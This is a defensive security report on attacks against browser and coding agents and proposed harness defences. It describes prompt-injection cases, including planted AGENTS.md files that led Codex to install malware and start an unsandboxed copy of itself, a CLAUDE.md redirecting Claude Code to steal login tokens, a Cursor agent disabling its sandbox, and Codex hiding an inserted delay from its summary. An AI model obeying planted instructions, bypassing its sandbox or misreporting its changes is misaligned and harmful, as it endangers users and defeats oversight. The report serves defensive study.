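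Very broad requests are worse, because an agent may treat them as consent to everything. Shapira and colleagues asked Operator to summarise a page, adding that the user was going for coffee and that it should handle the job "end-to-end". Operator posted an embarrassing comment that an attacker had planted, without asking, and treated this as part of the summary. They found it much harder to get Operator to post anything unconfirmed when they left out the addition.

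The destination can also change during the task. In another of their tests, a comment claimed that the page was outdated and linked to a newer version, and Operator followed the link to an unrelated news site. A forged notice that the accounting site has moved its upload page could work the same way. If the permission includes the origin the user named, the harness will detect the change and can ask the user.

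This works only if the permission comes from the user's own words, because a model that has already read the portal's pages may have taken a destination from those pages. The harness should therefore write the permission from the user's message before the agent opens any page, and let only the user change it afterwards.

A user can name both the file and the recipient but forget that the file contains sensitive information, such as the credentials in the document from Ding's benchmark. So even after such a specific request, a harness that finds passwords or identity numbers in an outgoing file has good reason to interrupt, and the prompt should list what the harness found.

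Wang and colleagues built a stricter version of this check, called SOPGuard, into BrowserOS. Whenever the agent is about to write data from one origin into another, SOPGuard stops and warns the user, and continues only if the user approves. It reduced the leaks in their benchmark to zero and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%. The prompt appears at the right moment, when the data and the destination are both known. But it appears even if the user has already named the accounting site, so an agent that files 50 invoices could prompt the user 50 times. Inferring permission from the user's original request would remove most of those prompts.

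### What products check before a file leaves

Whether to upload a file depends on its content, the recipient, the account and the task. No control that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google currently documents covers all four well.

| Control | Content | Recipient | Account | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload checks in Claude Code | File name, folder, size and links | Site permissions | No | Only if an automatic reviewer judges the action |
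| Codex's Chrome extension | No | Approval for each website | No | Approval can last for one chat |
| Chrome's origin sets | No | Each origin | No | A model judges whether a site is relevant |
| Google's data-loss rules for companies | Kinds of sensitive data | Web address | The employee's access rights | No |

Claude Code can work in the user's Chrome and attach files from the machine to upload fields. Anthropic lists four reasons an upload may fail. Claude can upload a file only if the session may read it, so a rule that denies reading also blocks uploading. Each upload is limited to 10 MB in total. Claude refuses a file with several hard links, which are extra names for the same data on the disk. From version 2.1.293, it also refuses files whose name or folder suggests credentials, such as .env, files ending in .pem or .key, and anything in the .ssh folder.

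The read rule is the strongest of these, because it also keeps the contents away from the model, which could otherwise type them into a page. But it doesn't prevent an agent from uploading a file it is allowed to read, and a bookkeeping agent has to read invoices. The refusal of hard links presumably stops someone from reaching a forbidden file under a second name, though Anthropic doesn't give the reason. Its suggested workaround is to copy the file and upload the copy, and a copy can have any name. The name check would catch a key file in its usual place, but not the same key pasted into notes.txt, or "payslip-march.pdf", which doesn't look like a credential. The size limit does little against theft, since a list of passwords takes up only a few kilobytes.

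The user's permission settings in the Chrome extension determine whether Claude may act on the receiving site. In auto mode, the extension skips its own site check for any browser action that the automatic reviewer approves, unless the user's rules block Claude in Chrome from at least one site. When the extension skips its check, the reviewer has to judge the recipient.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar extension. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* requires users to turn on "Allow access to file URLs" in Chrome's extension settings before Codex can upload local files through Chrome. But a user who turns it on to upload one invoice gives the extension access to file addresses in general, and has to remember to turn it off again. Perplexity blocked Comet's agent from this same kind of address.

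By default, Codex also asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for one chat or permanently. OpenAI labels the option to stop asking about websites as an elevated risk. Approving the accounting site lets Codex both read its help pages and send it files. OpenAI's company settings avoid this by having a separate permission for uploads.

**Chrome's origin sets.** Google limits which websites its Chrome agent can combine in a task. Parker describes two sets of origins for each session, one where the agent can only read and one where it can also click and type. A gating function, which isn't exposed to untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task and can join a set. Data from the readable sites can go only to the writable ones. On the invoice errand, the portal and the accounting site would both have to be writable, because the agent clicks on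 both. The agent would need the gate's approval to open the free converter.

Chrome also has a check that doesn't depend on a model. When the agent composes a web address itself, Chrome allows it only if it is already known and public. That should block the method that worked on Comet, because an address with a stolen password in it is new. Zenity's researchers could get Gemini to open a malicious address only by splitting it into pieces for Gemini to put back together, and they reported that flaw too.

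Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome's first version of origin sets was simpler than the design and tracked only the set of writable sites. That would explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Gemini read embedded frames from other origins, though the gate might also have judged their test frames relevant. They point out that Google hasn't explained how the gate decides what is relevant or how well its decisions hold up against hostile input. Writing for Google in August 2026, Berschadski repeats that the agent can reach only relevant sites but doesn't say whether Chrome now tracks both sets.

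Even the full design would not restrict which account the agent uploads to. An origin set that includes the company's cloud drive also includes the user's personal drive on the same service. Because the agent can write to both invoice sites, it could also copy data from the company's books to the supplier's portal without leaving the permitted set.

**Company data-loss rules** come closest to checking the content itself. Google sells a version of Chrome that inspects what employees and their agents send out. According to Google's instructions for writing such a rule, an administrator can select "File uploaded" as a trigger for Chrome. The ready-made templates look for data such as credit card numbers and bank account details, according to a guide from the Android Enterprise Community, Google's forum for administrators.

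The invoice contains the supplier's bank details, so a content inspection rule that blocks bank details would stop the upload to the accounting site as well as the one to the converter. The administrator has to exempt the accounting site by its address, and then any invoice can go there, into any account. An employee's agent also has the same access as the employee, which is a sensible upper limit but far more than one errand requires.

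Some gaps depend on the administrator's settings. Google warns that Chrome doesn't check some files for sensitive data, including password-protected files and those larger than 50 MB, and the administrator chooses what happens to them. If they are allowed through, an agent could password-protect a file and send it unexamined. The guide for administrators adds that whether a rule can block an upload depends on the "Delay file upload" setting. Without the delay, the file could reach the other site before the scan finishes, and the rule could only report the upload.

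Google also gives two different answers about which employees can use the agent. Its help page on Gemini in Chrome says managed users don't yet have auto browse, while a Google product post says administrators can now turn it on for eligible Workspace users.

Chrome's data-loss rules apply only to data that passes through Chrome. An agent with a terminal can send the same invoice with curl, which bypasses them. A company that relies on these rules therefore has to limit which servers the agent's terminal can contact.

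## July to October 2026: instruction files planted in the Downloads folder

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code look for certain text files in the folder where the user starts them, and follow the instructions in them. Many people start these agents in Downloads, where browsers save whatever websites send. In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security reported finding a plain text file in a customer's Downloads folder that had steered the customer's agent toward malware, although no person had run a program.

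### Why a coding agent obeys a text file

AGENTS.md is a file of standing instructions that developers write for coding agents, such as which tools to use and how to run a project's tests. Codex, Cursor and several other agents read it. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic recommends for anything the user would otherwise have to explain again. The harness puts the text into the model's context at the start of a session, and the model treats it as guidance from the user's side, but the computer never runs either file.

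According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex looks for instruction files in each folder from the project's top folder down to the current one, and takes at most one from each. If it can't find a project, it checks only the current folder. If Codex starts in Downloads, it will therefore normally read an AGENTS.md that sits directly in that folder.

Since September 18, 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md, according to *Claude Code Memory*. It also checks every folder above the one it starts in, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out. A session started in Downloads/invoices would therefore also read an AGENTS.md planted in Downloads.

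An AI agent can give an instruction file more weight than an ordinary request. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes an attacker who used Claude Code to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first. The attacker then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised break-in tests) into CLAUDE.md, and Claude adopted them in every later session. The new wording may have mattered as much as the file it was in. The attacker was also steering their own agent, not somebody else's.

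As a safeguard, both products require the user to trust a folder first. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the security firm Mindgard found that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can keep trusting a project after its settings files have changed, because the trust belongs to the folder's path. This is tolerable for a project folder, which changes when its developers change it, but Downloads changes whenever a website sends a file, so trust granted in March also covers files that arrive in October.

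Many users don't consider whether to trust a project. Gal Weizman of Forever Security said in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

### The file on a customer's machine

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, begins with an alert from the firm's monitoring software, which had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package, from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Weizman and a colleague, Omer Samet, traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The 13 KB file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but a section near the end presented the installation as tool setup to do before starting the user's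 task.

Nobody knew how the file had arrived. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md into Downloads without a click or an approval. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers assume that a browser downloaded the file from a compromised site. This is plausible, but an archive, a chat attachment or another program could also have put it there. The report's subtitle describes attackers dropping such files from the web, which this case does not establish.

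David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that the malware campaign behind function-color targets Windows, but the planted file started the installation through launchctl, a macOS tool. It is unclear what the package would have done on a Mac.

The case shows that a hostile instruction file was in a real Downloads folder and that a real agent had begun to follow it.

### Tests on Codex and Claude Code

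Forever Security then ran the customer's file, unchanged, in an isolated virtual machine. The attack on Codex went as follows:

1. The user opens Codex in Downloads and gives it any task.
2. Before starting the task, Codex adds an entry called "project tools" to its own settings. The entry registers an MCP server, a small program that gives an agent extra tools, and the command that starts it installs function-color.
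3. Codex's sandbox blocks the network, so Codex starts a second copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox switched off.
4. The package installs and its code runs.
5. Later Codex sessions load the same entry, whichever folder they start in, because the settings apply to the whole computer.

The malware ran in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once. They found that the agent refuses a short request to install the package, so the document's length and dull tone seem to be part of the attack.

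Accounts of the third step differ. David writes that the planted file included the instruction to start an unprotected copy, while KIberblick quotes Forever Security as saying that the model wrote the flag itself. If the model did, deleting that line from the file would not have stopped the attack. Forever Security had seen similar behavior in its separate research on built-in browsers. When Cursor's sandbox blocked a command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had asked it to.

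The rate of over 90% may also depend on how Forever Security had configured Codex. OpenAI documents a default sandbox that typically confines Codex to the current workspace, and an approval policy for actions outside it. Codex's global settings file is outside Downloads, so under those defaults a write to it should need the user's approval. Someone who has kept the prompts on might therefore be better protected.

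For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, because the customer's file targeted Codex. The new file asked the agent to save a settings change that sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server, which the file described as a company's internal gateway. Each request carries the user's login token. The researchers replayed a captured token against Anthropic's service and gained control of the account without running any code on the victim's machine. At the next session in that folder, their server could pose as the model and send commands for the agent to run.

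Claude made the settings change about half the time. The file also included an instruction to start a helper agent, which connected through the hostile server at once. This let the researchers run code within the same session in about a fifth of tests. KIberblick says the approval prompt stopped the other half of the attempts. Help Net Security mentions both the prompt and Claude's own tendency to refuse changes that look wrong, so it isn't clear how many attempts the prompt stopped.

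The two rates can't be used to rank the products, because one comes from a criminal's file and the other from the researchers' own file, which had a different goal. The researchers did find Claude much harder to fool.

### How many people are exposed

Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* adds that Claude Code alone started in Downloads more than 1,300 times on customers' machines. Weizman says people run agents there because they want to tidy the folder or do something with a file they have just downloaded.

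The figures are easy to overinterpret. The firm's customers are companies, so "half" could mean that one employee at each did this once. There is no total to compare the 1,300 sessions with. The quarter of sessions that open a browser may not be the ones in Downloads, and the concern is an agent that picks up a planted file while browsing and later reads it as instructions. Forever Security also sells monitoring for AI agents, and companies that buy it probably use agents more than most.

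The news site BleepingComputer has independently confirmed that the attack can deliver its file. It visited the firm's demonstration page and received an AGENTS.md file containing harmless text, as David reports. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking and showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. BleepingComputer didn't test whether an agent would obey the file.

Independent tests also found that agents obey instruction files, though these tests did not involve the Downloads folder. In July, Backslash Security showed that Codex's non-interactive mode follows an AGENTS.md file before the user's task, with no approval prompt. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an earlier test in which the company's red team built a hostile code library that writes its own AGENTS.md when Codex installs it. Codex then inserted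 a five-minute delay into the user's program and left the change out of its summary.

Researchers found 120 domains where llms.txt, a file that websites publish for AI agents to read, pointed to code packages or domain names that nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. They registered some of the names with harmless packages that reported back when installed. A Fortune 500 company's machine reported back within an hour, and a few dozen others followed. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that records of which program started each installation showed that Claude, Codex and another agent, Hermes, were involved.

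Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the Downloads research. Their documentation advises starting agents in the project's own folder. In response to a similar report from NVIDIA, OpenAI said the attack added little risk beyond that of the compromised library. That is a fair point, since the attacker's code was already running, but it doesn't apply to Downloads, where the attacker needs only a browser that saves a text file.

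Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever Security's July reports about their built-in browsers, citing the prompt that asks users to trust a project. But Anthropic accepted a report that another firm filed a day later. OpenAI had not answered by October 29.

### Why quarantine missed it

Windows and macOS let a marked text file through because it isn't a program. Forever Security argues that the planted file behaves like an executable "in an agent's hands" but that none of the guardrails for executables apply. The later stages avoid those guardrails too. npm runs from the command line, which the download checks mostly don't cover, and changing a web address in a settings file doesn't involve a program.

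Virus scanners have the same problem. In *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), Google's security staff examined the files that coding agents rely on and sorted them into files that run commands, files that instruct the agent, files that connect it to tools and servers, and extensions. VirusTotal, Google's service that runs many antivirus engines on a file, often detected nothing in the hostile examples because they are correctly written and contain no exploit.

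One sample was a tasks.json, a file that can run commands when someone opens the project in a code editor. It fetched code from the web and ran it in memory. Scanners missed it for several days, and Google has tied it to a known group of attackers. Another was a skill file, a reusable set of instructions for an agent. It directed the agent to send out passwords and keys as "maintenance" and not to tell the user. It had gone almost two months undetected.

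Two settings files closely resemble Forever Security's test on Claude Code. Each replaced Anthropic's address with a third party's, which would send prompts, source code and credentials to that party. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found warning signs about one of the services, such as no verifiable company behind it and payment only in cryptocurrency. But each file also included an API key, and a service that resells cheap access to Claude would need its customers to make the same change, so some users may have installed these files knowingly. The samples show that such redirections exist outside the laboratory, but not that anyone planted them.

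Google recommends having an AI model read the files for their intent, a service it sells. It also recommends rules on which agent files a code repository may contain, and fewer permissions for the agents. Such a scanner could read an AGENTS.md in Downloads as easily as one in a repository. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a study in which 15 people each reviewed three project documents with planted instructions, and none of them found any. So Forever Security's advice to read any instruction file you didn't write is weak protection against 13 KB of guidelines. Deleting any such file found in Downloads is safer and takes less skill.

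### Is there anything to patch?

Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. No line of code is faulty, but the comparison with browsers weakens the claim. A browser can safely display a hostile page only because the page can't run commands on the computer, and Codex had no such limit on the text in AGENTS.md.

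Vendors have also changed this kind of design before. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) counts three patches from Anthropic in six months for attacks through settings files. Check Point's researchers found a flaw in Claude Code that let an attacker route a developer's session through a hostile server, and ETN reports that it is fixed. Several defences against planted text files look feasible, though their drawbacks differ.

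The simplest fix is never to load instruction files from Downloads, regardless of what the user has trusted. The agent could still tidy the folder or convert a PDF there, since neither task needs an AGENTS.md. The rule would affect people who unpack a project in Downloads and work on it there. Their agent would ignore the project's instructions and perhaps run the wrong tests, so they would have to move the folder. The rule also needs to cover whichever folder the browser saves downloads to, since users can change it.

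Claude Code already has something close to this. According to claude.nagdy.me, a setting can make it ignore AGENTS.md or load only the instructions that the user's organisation manages. But users have to know the setting exists, and ignoring AGENTS.md doesn't protect against a planted CLAUDE.md.

A harness could instead refuse any instruction file that carries a download mark, or ask the user about it by name. This would work in any folder and would cover the route that Forever Security demonstrated, at least on Windows and macOS. Developers who copy projects with Git would see no difference, because Git doesn't mark files. Those who download a project as a ZIP could get one question per project. The check would miss files that never got a mark or lost it. An AGENTS.md that an agent or a library writes on the machine, as in NVIDIA's test, also has no mark, so it would need rules about files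 that agents write.

Giving each task its own download folder would keep a file that a browser agent picked up on Monday away from a coding session on Friday. The folder must be outside Downloads, since Claude Code also reads instruction files from parent folders, and the agent shouldn't use it as its working folder. Users would have to look for files in unfamiliar places, and a contract needed for two tasks would have to be copied or moved. A harness that already holds new files back, as the approval states require, would move the approved invoice to its proper folder anyway. Task folders would not affect files that the user's own browser saves in Downloads.

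Mindgard proposes tying trust to the contents of the files and asking the user again when they change. This would cause few prompts in Downloads, where a new AGENTS.md is rare and suspicious, but many in a busy project where colleagues edit the instructions every week. The harness could keep prompts rare by asking only when a change came from outside the user's team, but it would then need to know who made the change.

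Protecting the agent's settings would limit the damage after an agent has been fooled. Both of Forever Security's attacks depended on the agent rewriting its own settings. The harness could block the model from changing them and show the user a separate window for adding a server or changing the model provider's address. People who ask their agent to install tools would lose some convenience. Companies that route traffic through their own gateway would have to set the address centrally instead of in each project.

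Protecting the settings only works if the operating system enforces it, because a command outside the sandbox can write to any file the user can. The harness would also have to stop the model from starting a copy of itself without safeguards, which would break some automated scripts that do this on purpose. Protected settings wouldn't prevent one bad installation, but they would keep it from recurring in later sessions.

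All of these defences remove the special authority of a few file names, but an agent also reads ordinary documents. In July the AI Now Institute, a research group, added a note to a Python library's README suggesting a security script that secretly started a hostile program. When a user asked for a security review, Claude Code and Codex ran the program in modes where the agent approves its own commands. The Hacker News reports that no trust prompt appeared, because a README isn't a settings file. In some runs the newer models noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

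## 2026: provenance records and labels that follow a file

Most defences against planted instruction files depend on knowing where a text file came from. A download mark is a poor source for that because it holds at most two web addresses and many ordinary operations remove it. A harness can keep its own, fuller provenance record. In 2026, several research groups also built ways to carry provenance information along when an agent copies, summarises or acts on what it has read.

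### A record for the March invoice

The fields below are this report's design, not a vendor's. They assume the harness saves each download into a holding folder, as the approval states require, so it gets the file before any other program can change it.

| Field | Question | Where the harness gets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source origin | Which website delivered the bytes? | The address of the browser's final response |
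| Redirects | Which addresses passed the request along? | The browser's network log |
| Initiating page | Which page held the link? | The tab in which the download began |
| Started by | Did the user or the agent start it, and at which step? | The harness's list of actions |
| Task | What had the user asked for? | The user's message, word for word |
| Account | Whose login fetched it? | The user, when signing in |
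| Time | When did the download finish? | The computer's clock |
| Size and hash | Is this still the file that arrived? | The bytes |
| Declared type | What kind of file did the server announce? | The server's response |
| Detected type | What kind of file do the bytes contain? | A program that examines them |
| Signature | Whose key signed it, and has anything changed since? | A signature check |
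| Scan | What did a malware scanner find, and when? | The scanner's report |
| Approvals | Who allowed what, for which hash, and until when? | The harness's approval log |
| Parent file | Which file did this one come from? | The harness, when it unpacks or converts a file |

Redirects matter because many sites keep their files with a storage company. The final address may belong to a host that serves thousands of unrelated customers, and only the chain of addresses connects the file with the supplier's portal. Web addresses can also contain passwords or access tokens, which is why Microsoft hesitated over its own download marks. The harness should remove these secrets before it saves the record.

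The account is the hardest field to fill. Only the website can interpret its session cookies, so the harness can detect a session but not whose it is. It could read the name at the top of the page, but a page can display any name. Asking the user once, at sign-in, is more reliable, although the answer becomes outdated if somebody later switches accounts in the same browser.

After the user has approved the invoice's release to the company's folder, its record might look like this:

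```
file             file-0412
source origin    https://portal.supplier.example
delivered from   https://portal.supplier.example/files/march.pdf
redirected from  https://portal.supplier.example/invoices/march/download
initiating page  https://portal.supplier.example/invoices
started by       agent, step 7 (click)
task             "Download the March invoice from the supplier's
                 portal and upload it to our company's books."
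account          accounts@company.example (named by user at sign-in)
finished         2026-03-12 10:00:04 UTC
size             84,212 bytes
sha-256          5e1f09c2...b7a4
declared type    application/pdf
detected type    PDF, no scripts, no embedded files
signature        none
scan             nothing found, 10:00:06
approvals        readable as data: harness rule, 10:00:07
                 openable: administrator's rule for this portal, 10:00:07
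                 release to Company/Invoices: user, 10:01:30, until 11:00
parent file      none
```

SHA-256 is a common way to compute a hash, and a real record would hold all 64 characters. The scan line includes a time because scanners detect new threats late. For several days they missed one of the hostile project files that Google's staff examined, so a clean result from March is weak evidence in October that a file is safe.

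### What the hash shows

A matching hash shows that two files have the same bytes, but not that the contents are harmless or true, or that the supplier wrote them. If an attacker forged a PDF on the portal before the agent fetched it, the harness can detect this only with something from outside the download, such as a hash that the supplier sends by another route or a digital signature.

The hash is also useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the supplier phones in April to say the March invoice was a fake. The harness can search the user's folders for files with the same hash, whatever their names are now, and the approvals show where the user allowed the file to be sent. The search misses any copy that somebody has edited, so the record needs a field for parent files.

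### Why the harness has to write the record

A model could produce a record that looks just like this one, but it would be much weaker evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sorts records by how they are created. The software that runs the agent emits some as events happen, and a person or a model infers others afterwards. The agent's own reports of what it did are the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

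Planted text makes a model's account of a file's source even less reliable. The gist in the Trail of Bits test got an agent to describe a document as being about butterflies, and an invoice could likewise get an agent to write "source: company accounts department". Text in the file can't alter the recorded address if the harness copies it from the browser's response. The model's account, such as its reason for choosing one link over another, may still be worth keeping in a field that the harness marks as the model's claim.

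The agent also mustn't be able to edit the log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found little reporting of logs that protect against later changes, so most logs are only as trustworthy as whoever holds them. On one person's computer, it is probably enough to store the log under an account that the agent can't write to. A company whose auditors rely on the log could include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored after it. It could also send copies of the log to another machine.

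Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to warn the user when an agent is about to write one site's data into another site's page. It keeps a database of everything the agent has read, with the origin of each item. The harness fills in the origin of text that comes from a page, but it has no record of which sources the model used to compose new text, such as the average of figures from two sites. For that text, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier items it used and gives the result all of their origins.

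When two to ten origins were involved, the origin sets from GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 had an average overlap of at least 0.955 with those of human annotators, where 1 is a perfect match. This overlap measures only unintentional errors on ordinary pages. A model controlled by planted text could leave out an origin, and the check would not catch the omission.

### Copies, archives and converted files

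Copying or renaming a file doesn't change its bytes, so a harness can hash any file and look up its provenance record, even if the file has been on a USB stick that stripped its download mark. One hash may match two records, for instance when the same invoice came from the portal and also as an attachment from a stranger. Because the bytes are identical, the portal's record is good evidence about the contents of both copies. Approvals should apply only to the task that received them.

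Unpacking an archive creates new files whose hashes aren't in any record. The harness has to write a record for each file, name the archive as its parent, and copy the archive's source fields. It shouldn't copy the approvals, because a user who agreed to open a ZIP from the supplier hasn't seen the forty files inside, and one of them may be a program. Each extracted file should start in the "arrived" state.

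A converter that turns the PDF into a spreadsheet also creates a new file with a parent. If a program reads several files and writes one, all the files it read are parents. W3C's provenance standard has a relation for this, *derive*, which records that one thing was made by transforming another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that the relation establishes descent but not whether the transformation was correct. If a converter drops a digit from the invoice amount, the spreadsheet still counts as derived from the invoice.

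The record stays behind when the file leaves the machine. If a company keeps one record store for all its staff, a colleague who downloads the invoice from the accounting site can find the original entry by the file's hash, as long as the site returns the bytes unchanged. If the site compresses or redraws the PDF, the hash changes and the lookup fails.

All of this works only for operations that the harness performs or detects. A shell script can rename a file, or another program can rewrite it, without the harness detecting the change.

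### Agent-Warden: tracking in the kernel

Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program or open a file. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, therefore put the tracking there. Their system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever chosen events occur. It starts by marking the agent's own process, meaning the running program, and spreads the mark by four rules:

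1. A marked process passes the mark to every process it starts.
2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
3. An unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

Renaming changes nothing, because the kernel attaches the mark to the file itself and not to its name.

In the test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and had it renamed. A separate monitoring script, unrelated to the agent, then read the file under its new name. Langfuse, which logs what agent applications report about themselves, did not trace the activity past the file. Agent-Warden linked the monitoring script to the agent in all 120 runs (30 for each of its two storage methods on each of two machines). Cui and colleagues then measured Agent-Warden's overhead on 1,000 rapid cycles of starting programs and reading,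 writing and renaming files. The work took 0.2% to 3.5% longer and used 0.6% to 3.7% more system processor time.

The researchers wrote the scenario and the expected result in advance, so the 120 successes show that the rules work as designed, but not how they would perform on a busy office computer. Cui and colleagues keep the marks in memory, where a restart or a memory shortage can erase them. Agent-Warden only observes and doesn't block anything. It doesn't track reads and writes through memory-mapped files, which bypass the usual calls, and it doesn't yet follow data through network connections or pipes between commands.

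The mark is also a single bit. It links a file to the agent but doesn't record the supplier's portal, the account or the task, so a harness would have to join it to the fuller records. The mark spreads easily. If a user displays one marked file in a terminal, the display command becomes marked by reading it, and the terminal's shell becomes marked when the command ends. From then on, everything the shell writes or starts is marked, including work unrelated to the agent.

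### When a model does the rewriting

A converter's output depends on its input file, but a model writing a summary may draw on anything in its context, such as the invoice, an email or last week's notes, and the harness can't determine which of them the model used.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes planted texts that get an agent to save them in a file it will load again later. The agent then acts on the text in a new session and passes it on to other agents. Zha and Wang tested these worms on three open-source agent frameworks. In each, one message from an ordinary account spread through a chain of three agents with no further help from a person. A chain also crossed from one framework to another.

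Their defence uses taint, a mark on data that an untrusted source may have influenced. Downloaded files start out tainted. Once a model has read a tainted file, the harness treats the model as contaminated and taints whatever it writes. A contaminated model can still summarise, sort and save ordinary files. Actions that could spread the influence, such as sending messages, running commands or changing stored memory and settings, either need approval or fail. The harness also refuses to load a tainted file into a model that can still take those actions freely.

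Only something outside the model can clear the model's output, such as a fixed validation program, a signature check, a person's approval, or a reset that empties the context. The rule is deliberately too strict. It treats everything the model reads as an influence because, Zha and Wang argue, nobody can decide in general whether a text has really influenced a model's later choices.

To keep the rule usable, one exception lets a trusted program examine a tainted file and give the model a short result in a fixed form, such as an error code, "valid" or a hash, without contaminating the model. In the invoice task, an agent that only has to file the PDF can work from "valid PDF, nothing found" without reading any of the supplier's text. An agent that reads the PDF to find the due date becomes contaminated, so its upload needs approval.

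Zha and Wang prove that these rules prevent planted text from completing the cycle of being saved, read again and acted on. The proof assumes that the harness controls every reading and every risky action, and that taint survives between sessions and stays with a file when its path changes. An agent with an unrestricted terminal breaks the first assumption. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of the three frameworks, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated and, by their account, left normal work undisturbed. They give no success rates for normal work, and they are withholding their delay measurements until the affected developers have addressed the flaws.

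### NeuroTaint: finding the influence afterwards

A less cautious approach is to let the agent work and reconstruct later which source influenced which action. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint to do this from an agent's logs. For each risky action, it goes back through everything the agent had read and looks for traces, starting with the cheapest test:

1. NeuroTaint adds a unique code to each source text when the agent reads it, and checks whether the code turns up in the action.
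2. It measures how much wording the source and the action share.
3. It compares their meaning, using a model that turns sentences into numbers, so that a paraphrase still matches.
4. It repeats the comparison with short passages of a long source, in case one planted paragraph is lost among pages of harmless text.
5. If all of these find nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained something neutral.

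The last step covers cases where a source influences an agent's actions without the source's wording appearing in the output. In one of the paper's examples, a poisoned search result contains an instruction for the agent to submit its results to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent sends its own research there, and nothing it sends resembles the search result. NeuroTaint also saves its records between sessions, so it can trace a forecast that an agent stored one day and reused in a report three days later.

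Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from an untrusted source reached or caused the risky action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). FIDES, an earlier system that labels an agent's sources and tools, scored 0.522, and random guessing would score about 0.5. The audit took 0.25 seconds per run on average, and each query to the language model used about 457 tokens (word fragments).

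The comparison favours NeuroTaint in that Cai and colleagues built the 400 scenarios around the kinds of influence it was made to find, while FIDES was made to block actions as they happen. On the basic form of InjecAgent, an existing test with different labels, the two scored almost the same, at 0.994 and 0.993.

False alarms would matter more in daily use than in the test. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios, or 8%. If ten errands in a thousand leaked something, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 79 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since most of the false alarms came from scenarios designed to be confusing. NeuroTaint also audits after the fact, so it can't stop a payslip from leaking. It is better suited to filling in parent fields, which the harness should mark as inferred, and to tracing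 what a forged invoice has affected.

### Labels that the harness checks before an action

To stop an action, the harness must check the file first, and reading the file's whole history each time would be slow. A label condenses that history into two parts. The integrity label records whether the data may influence actions, and the reader set lists who may see it. Computer scientists have worked with labels like these since the 1970s in information-flow control. Zverev and colleagues adapted them for browser agents in SPIDES, published in October 2026.

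When an agent combines two pieces of data, SPIDES computes the label of the result like this:

```
integrity(A + B) = trusted only if A and B are both trusted
readers(A + B)   = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)
```

The ∩ sign means intersection, the readers that both sets share. If the user and a shop may see A, and the user and a bank may see B, only the user may see a text made from both. Combining texts can therefore make a label stricter but never looser.

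The model's context also has a label. It begins as trusted and readable by everyone, and it takes on the label of whatever the model sees. To keep the label from becoming stricter too soon, SPIDES replaces any part of a page that would tighten it with a placeholder. On a shop's page, the model would see the product name and price, one placeholder for a customer's review and another for the user's saved card number. The model can send the hidden text to a second model, which has no tools and whose answer also goes behind a placeholder. Or it can reveal the text, and the context then keeps the stricter label.

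The rules for actions depend on the site. The user keeps a list of trusted sites and is assumed to have accounts only on those. The agent can click, submit a form or go to an address on a trusted site without approval only if there is no untrusted data in its context or in the action itself, because such an action could spend the user's money or delete something. Typing into a form without submitting it, and any of these actions on an untrusted site, are allowed if they meet that condition or if every reader set involved includes the receiving site. SPIDES always lets the agent look at pages and always blocks tools that run code in them. The user has to approve any action that fails its rule.

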